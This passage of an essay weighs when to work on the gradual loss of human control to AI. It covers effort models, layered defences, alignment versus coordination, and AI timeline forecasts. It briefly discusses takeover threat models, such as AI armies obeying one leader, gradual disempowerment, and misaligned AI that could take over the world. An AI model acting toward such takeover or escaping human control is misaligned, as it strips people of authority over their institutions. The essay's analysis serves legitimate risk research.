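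Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumed that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to their chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of work as on one that will receive 1,000. To compare soon work with later work, he multiplied three ratios, using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

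- how likely the soon case was compared with the later one (0.22)
- how relevant today's work would be to the soon case compared with the later one (1.5)
- how much total effort the later case would receive compared with the soon one (10)

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the researchers thought the soon case was less than a quarter as likely.

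His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today is still a 1 per cent increase decades later. Under this model, only the likelihoods and the amount of past work matter. The researchers' median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much past work. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He had only five to eight estimates of each ratio, and they varied so widely that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the answer.

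The likelihoods are out of date, since many forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner. The argument about total effort is still useful for slow failure, where each function has its own deadline. If a ministry plans to let AI decide benefit claims next year, only people working now can influence the terms. Far more people, with more knowledge, will have a chance to set the terms for AI judges in 2050.

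### Leaving problems to later AI

Some of those later workers may be AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. People would then face a rapid series of important, hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these decisions to more capable AI systems.

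Their examples suggest that a problem can wait if later help is likely to be better and nobody settles the matter in the meantime. AI diplomats might broker agreements that rivals couldn't reach by themselves, partly because an AI delegate can read a secret, negotiate with it in mind and then forget everything except the deal. Better technology might also help people reason and forecast.

The automated army is different. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If a government replaces them with AI systems that obey one leader, later advances in AI will serve that leader too, and better advice to everyone else may come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about space. Countries could agree on how to share its resources before anyone can seize them, but a country with a large lead has less reason to negotiate.

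A problem can wait for AI help if the help will arrive before the decision, the AI systems are reliable, and the people who need the help can still use it. A reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes people can align or control superintelligent AI, which nobody has established. If they can't, trustworthy help may never arrive.

The last condition may not hold in a slow failure. An AI adviser could tell the wholesaler's directors how to rebuild their purchasing department, but the advice would be useless if they could no longer afford to follow it. 80,000 Hours, in its profile of gradual disempowerment, the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, lists the objection that advanced AI will help people avoid it by default. It also lists the opposite worry, that there may be no good solutions. Because so little is known, it guesses that more research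 is the best way to help for now.

### Three chances to stop a slow failure

A society can do some of its work early and some late. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. The chance of extinction from a given risk is the product of its chances of getting past each layer, given that it got past the earlier ones.

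Their paper covers only extinction, but the same arithmetic works for a slow loss of control. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a serious problem arises, a 0.4 chance that people then fail to correct it, and a 0.5 chance that they then fail to recover. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The risk of a permanent loss is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Halving any of the three chances halves the risk to 0.05. No single layer decides the outcome in this model, because a permanent loss requires all three to fail. Effort therefore does the most good when it goes to whichever chance is easiest to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending on a layer where the chance of failure is close to 1 and hard to reduce. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, nobody can do much to keep the damage local, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids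 and storing food.

Prevention has this problem for some uses of AI. Companies already rank what billions of people watch by predicted engagement. If that is a serious problem, it has already arisen, and people can reduce the risk only through correction and recovery. For a use that nobody has adopted yet, all three layers are still available. Because the cheapest measures in each layer run out, a large budget should usually cover some work in all three, while a small one may be best spent on only the cheapest measures.

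Halving either the first chance or the last brings the final risk down to 0.05, but only prevention, which lowers the first, makes the problem itself less common. Recovery can also be very difficult, as in Critch and Russell's story of the Production Web.

The numbers also show what neglect can do. Suppose that during the early years nobody keeps records of human influence, trains replacements for retiring experts or gives an agency the power to intervene. The chance of a problem arising stays at 0.5, but the chances that correction fails and that recovery fails both rise to 0.9:

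0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

The risk is now about four times as high. Early work that only prevented this neglect would bring the risk back to 0.10 without making the original problem less likely. To get the same reduction only by preventing the original problem, people would have to cut its probability from 0.5 to about 0.12.

On these assumptions, much early work is valuable because it keeps late choices open. The upstream view is then right that work should be done early, but wrong if it includes the claim that the outcome is decided early. If the wholesaler keeps a few buyers in practice, its directors can wait until they know more before deciding whether it will order by machine in ten years.

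Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't model how one layer affects another, though they note that gradual changes can weaken a layer. For example, growing specialisation may weaken resilience. In a slow failure, layers could affect each other a lot, and these effects can also reduce the benefit of prevention. If early rules halve the chance of a problem but make people so complacent that the chance of failing to correct one doubles, the risk is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, which is still 0.10.

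### A test for what to do now

The strongest candidates for early work are tasks that take years, have to be done before people adopt AI, and would gain little from waiting. If a task takes a long time but can still be done after adoption, people can decide when to start by counting back from the date they will need it. If waiting would improve the work and it can still be done after adoption, they should usually wait.

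| Task | Takes a long time? | Opportunity closes with adoption? | Better done later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting known faults in AI objectives | No | Only if people lose authority over the system | Yes |
| Learning to check AI work that people can't easily judge | Probably | Yes, once AI does the checking | Partly |
| Setting up institutions with general powers | Yes | Partly, as opponents gain influence | Not by much |
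| Writing detailed standards | Yes | Partly | Usually |
| Measuring human influence | Yes | Yes, for the baseline | The methods, but not the early records |
| Preserving human skills and fallback systems | Yes | Yes | No |

Alignment needs two rows because its tasks differ. Developers can correct a known fault such as flattery after release, and AI agents now let them do this with much less effort. But those agents need tests that people trust. Within alignment, the strongest case for early effort is learning how to check research or factory designs that experts can't judge unaided. This may take a long chain of discoveries, and people would have to start while they can still tell good checks from bad ones.

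Institutions take years to create, as the drug bill of 1933 and the EU's AI Act show. People will know more later about which rules an institution should enforce, but they already know that it will need money, trained staff and the right to demand records. They can create a body with those general powers now and leave most of the detailed rules until later. In Ord's terms, such a body is a general-purpose resource, which stays useful if the danger differs from the one its founders expected. But its powers could be misused, and an industry could gain influence over it, so it needs limits from the start.

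There is less reason to work early on detailed standards than on institutions, because Collingridge's dilemma applies more strongly to standards. The exceptions are standards that shape what others build. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that early choices about technical protocols and legal liability still shape the internet, and that people have given little thought to equivalent rules for AI agents. Deciding how to identify an agent and who pays for the harm it causes will be harder once millions of agents rely on some other arrangement.

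Measuring human influence is well suited to early work. If nobody records how many of a ministry's decisions people made without AI in 2026, later researchers can't count them. The main difficulty is that nobody yet agrees on a good measure, and ministries could learn to score well on an official index without preserving human influence. The sensible early step is to keep plain records, such as who made each decision and whether anyone overruled the system, so that researchers can build better measures later.

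Human skills also pass the three-question test, but preserving them takes resources every year, and nobody has enough to preserve them all. The test gives the strongest case for preserving the skills people would need to check an AI system or replace it. Such a skill may need protection even before the system is adopted, because people can stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over (anticipatory disinvestment).

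A fallback system also has to work when the main one doesn't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing plans for a power cut on a computer. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it kept its only list of suppliers' phone numbers in the ordering system.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions can support both prevention and recovery, and that people can prepare for recovery before anything has failed. For example, an inspector who makes firms practise ordering by hand learns which firms have become dangerously dependent on AI and keeps their staff ready to take over. Such work strengthens both prevention and recovery, which is another reason to do it early.

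### Alignment or coordination?

The test gives no way to choose between two tasks that both pass it. Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch discussed this problem in 2021, after Christiano and Critch published their failure stories. Shah thought the two stories described much the same failure, with Christiano's emphasising poor alignment and Critch's emphasising poor coordination. He wrote, and Critch agreed, that the story would no longer seem very plausible if people removed or greatly reduced either problem.

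They disagreed about where the next researcher should go. Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would, all else equal, achieve more on intent alignment, but he thought it mattered more which subject the person found more interesting. Critch objected to almost everyone worried about existential risk working on alignment while almost nobody worked on cooperation between many people and AI systems. He said he wasn't telling people to leave alignment, and he suggested encouraging work on both. Another participant reminded him that he had earlier advised some researchers against working on making alignment easier or cheaper.

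If a failure needs both problems, the layered model treats them equally. Halving either one halves the risk, so the choice depends on which is easier to halve. Critch's argument then depends partly on how many people already work on each problem. If 100 people work on alignment and 10 on coordination, one more person adds 1 per cent to the first group and 10 per cent to the second. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption of diminishing returns, the newcomer does more good in coordination unless progress there is much harder, in which case Shah's preference would still be right. The two kinds of work also overlap, because cheaper alignment gives firms less reason to seek an advantage by using badly aligned systems.

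Kulveit and colleagues would reject the assumption that a failure needs both problems, because they think a society can lose control even with aligned AI. Their view strengthens the case for coordination, but it doesn't show that coordination researchers know what to do.

Shah later said Critch had convinced him that settling which was better at the margin wasn't very important. That seems reasonable for individual researchers, whose interests and abilities differ. Funders and governments can't avoid the question so easily, because they decide how many people can work on each. AI agents have since taken over some technical alignment work. Unless AI helps as much with treaties and competition policy, this is a reason to shift human effort towards the kind of work Critch favoured.

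### Short and long forecasts

How much of this work can finish in time depends on how fast AI improves. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) compares forecasts published or updated by March 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2030 for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. These are different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

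The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. Kokotajlo put an 80 per cent chance on a date between 2027 and some time after 2050, and Ord's equivalent range was 3 to 100 years. Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range. In July 2026 he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

The forecasts give a rough test for projects that take five years to produce results. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a project that its arrival would make worthless keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. The project is worth choosing over one that needs the same resources and produces results immediately if it would otherwise achieve at least 1.25 times as much. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50 per cent. If that were the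 deadline instead, the slow project would have to achieve at least twice as much. Neither threshold is very high, and Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

The same reply argues that most people should still focus on short forecasts because fewer people are working on them, it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and a fast transition may be more dangerous. It adds that work aimed at an early date will probably be fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date will probably be less useful if AI comes early. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Ord accepts that work aimed at an early date has special advantages but still recommends a balanced portfolio.

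A short forecast changes how people should do each task more than it changes which tasks they should do. If the deadline is 2030, a government has little time to create a new agency and would do better to give an existing one more staff and a right to see records. It can preserve skills mainly by keeping today's experts in practice, since most of them will still be of working age. If the deadline is 2045, many of those experts will have retired, so the government also has to pay for training places. A new agency, a new academic field or a change in how universities teach would also have time to produce results.

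For alignment, fast progress leaves researchers less time but gives them capable AI assistants sooner. Another reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the sooner advanced AI is expected, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time, so more people should try to slow AI down. Slowing it would also help with slow failure if people used the extra time to build the missing safeguards.

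Preparing for a late arrival requires different work. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry, China may be ahead in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. A law written around today's companies could be irrelevant by then. Proposals that look politically impossible now may also become possible, which is a reason to prepare them.

These forecasts all predict what AI will be able to do, but in a slow failure the opportunity for an early choice ends when people come to rely on AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, the wholesaler may still have years to choose to keep its buyers after AI becomes able to replace them. For film recommendations, the opportunity ended long before any of the milestones. A planner therefore needs a forecast of adoption for each function, which is another reason to record how much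 people already rely on AI.

### The cost of acting too early

Early action can waste effort, as with the researcher who spends ten years on the wrong part of AI. It can also delay benefits. In the two-period example, people who wait and learn nothing give up 10 for no gain, and patients could die if a hospital delays a good diagnostic tool. The test helps here because keeping records and backup staff lets people adopt a tool and still be able to stop using it.

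Early mistakes can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make commitments so much easier to enforce that two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. The technology that makes an early safeguard reliable could therefore also preserve a bad one. People who set up a safeguard before they understand the danger should include a way to revise it, even though opponents could then weaken it more easily.

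Appeals to urgency can backfire too. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Broad Timelines* complained that Anthropic and others use the possibility that AI will come soon to justify building it first and trying to make it safe, which speeds up the whole field. Another commenter answered that AI companies would do this whatever their justification. If the complaint is even partly right, a warning meant to encourage preparation can shorten the time available for it. Ord also warned in 2014 that growing a movement quickly could change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

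Early warnings can also damage credibility. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if someone correctly gives an early danger a 1 per cent chance, the warning will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99 per cent of cases. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. Ord expects some loss of credibility when 2027 passes, because many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He advises telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

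Giving a range of dates protects people who warn that an event will happen around a certain time, but it does less for those who warn of slow failure, because they expect things to look fine for years. The public could reasonably take each prosperous year as evidence against them. They would be in a stronger position if they said in advance what should change during those years, such as fewer trainee buyers or fewer orders overruled by people, and then published the figures whether or not they supported the warning.
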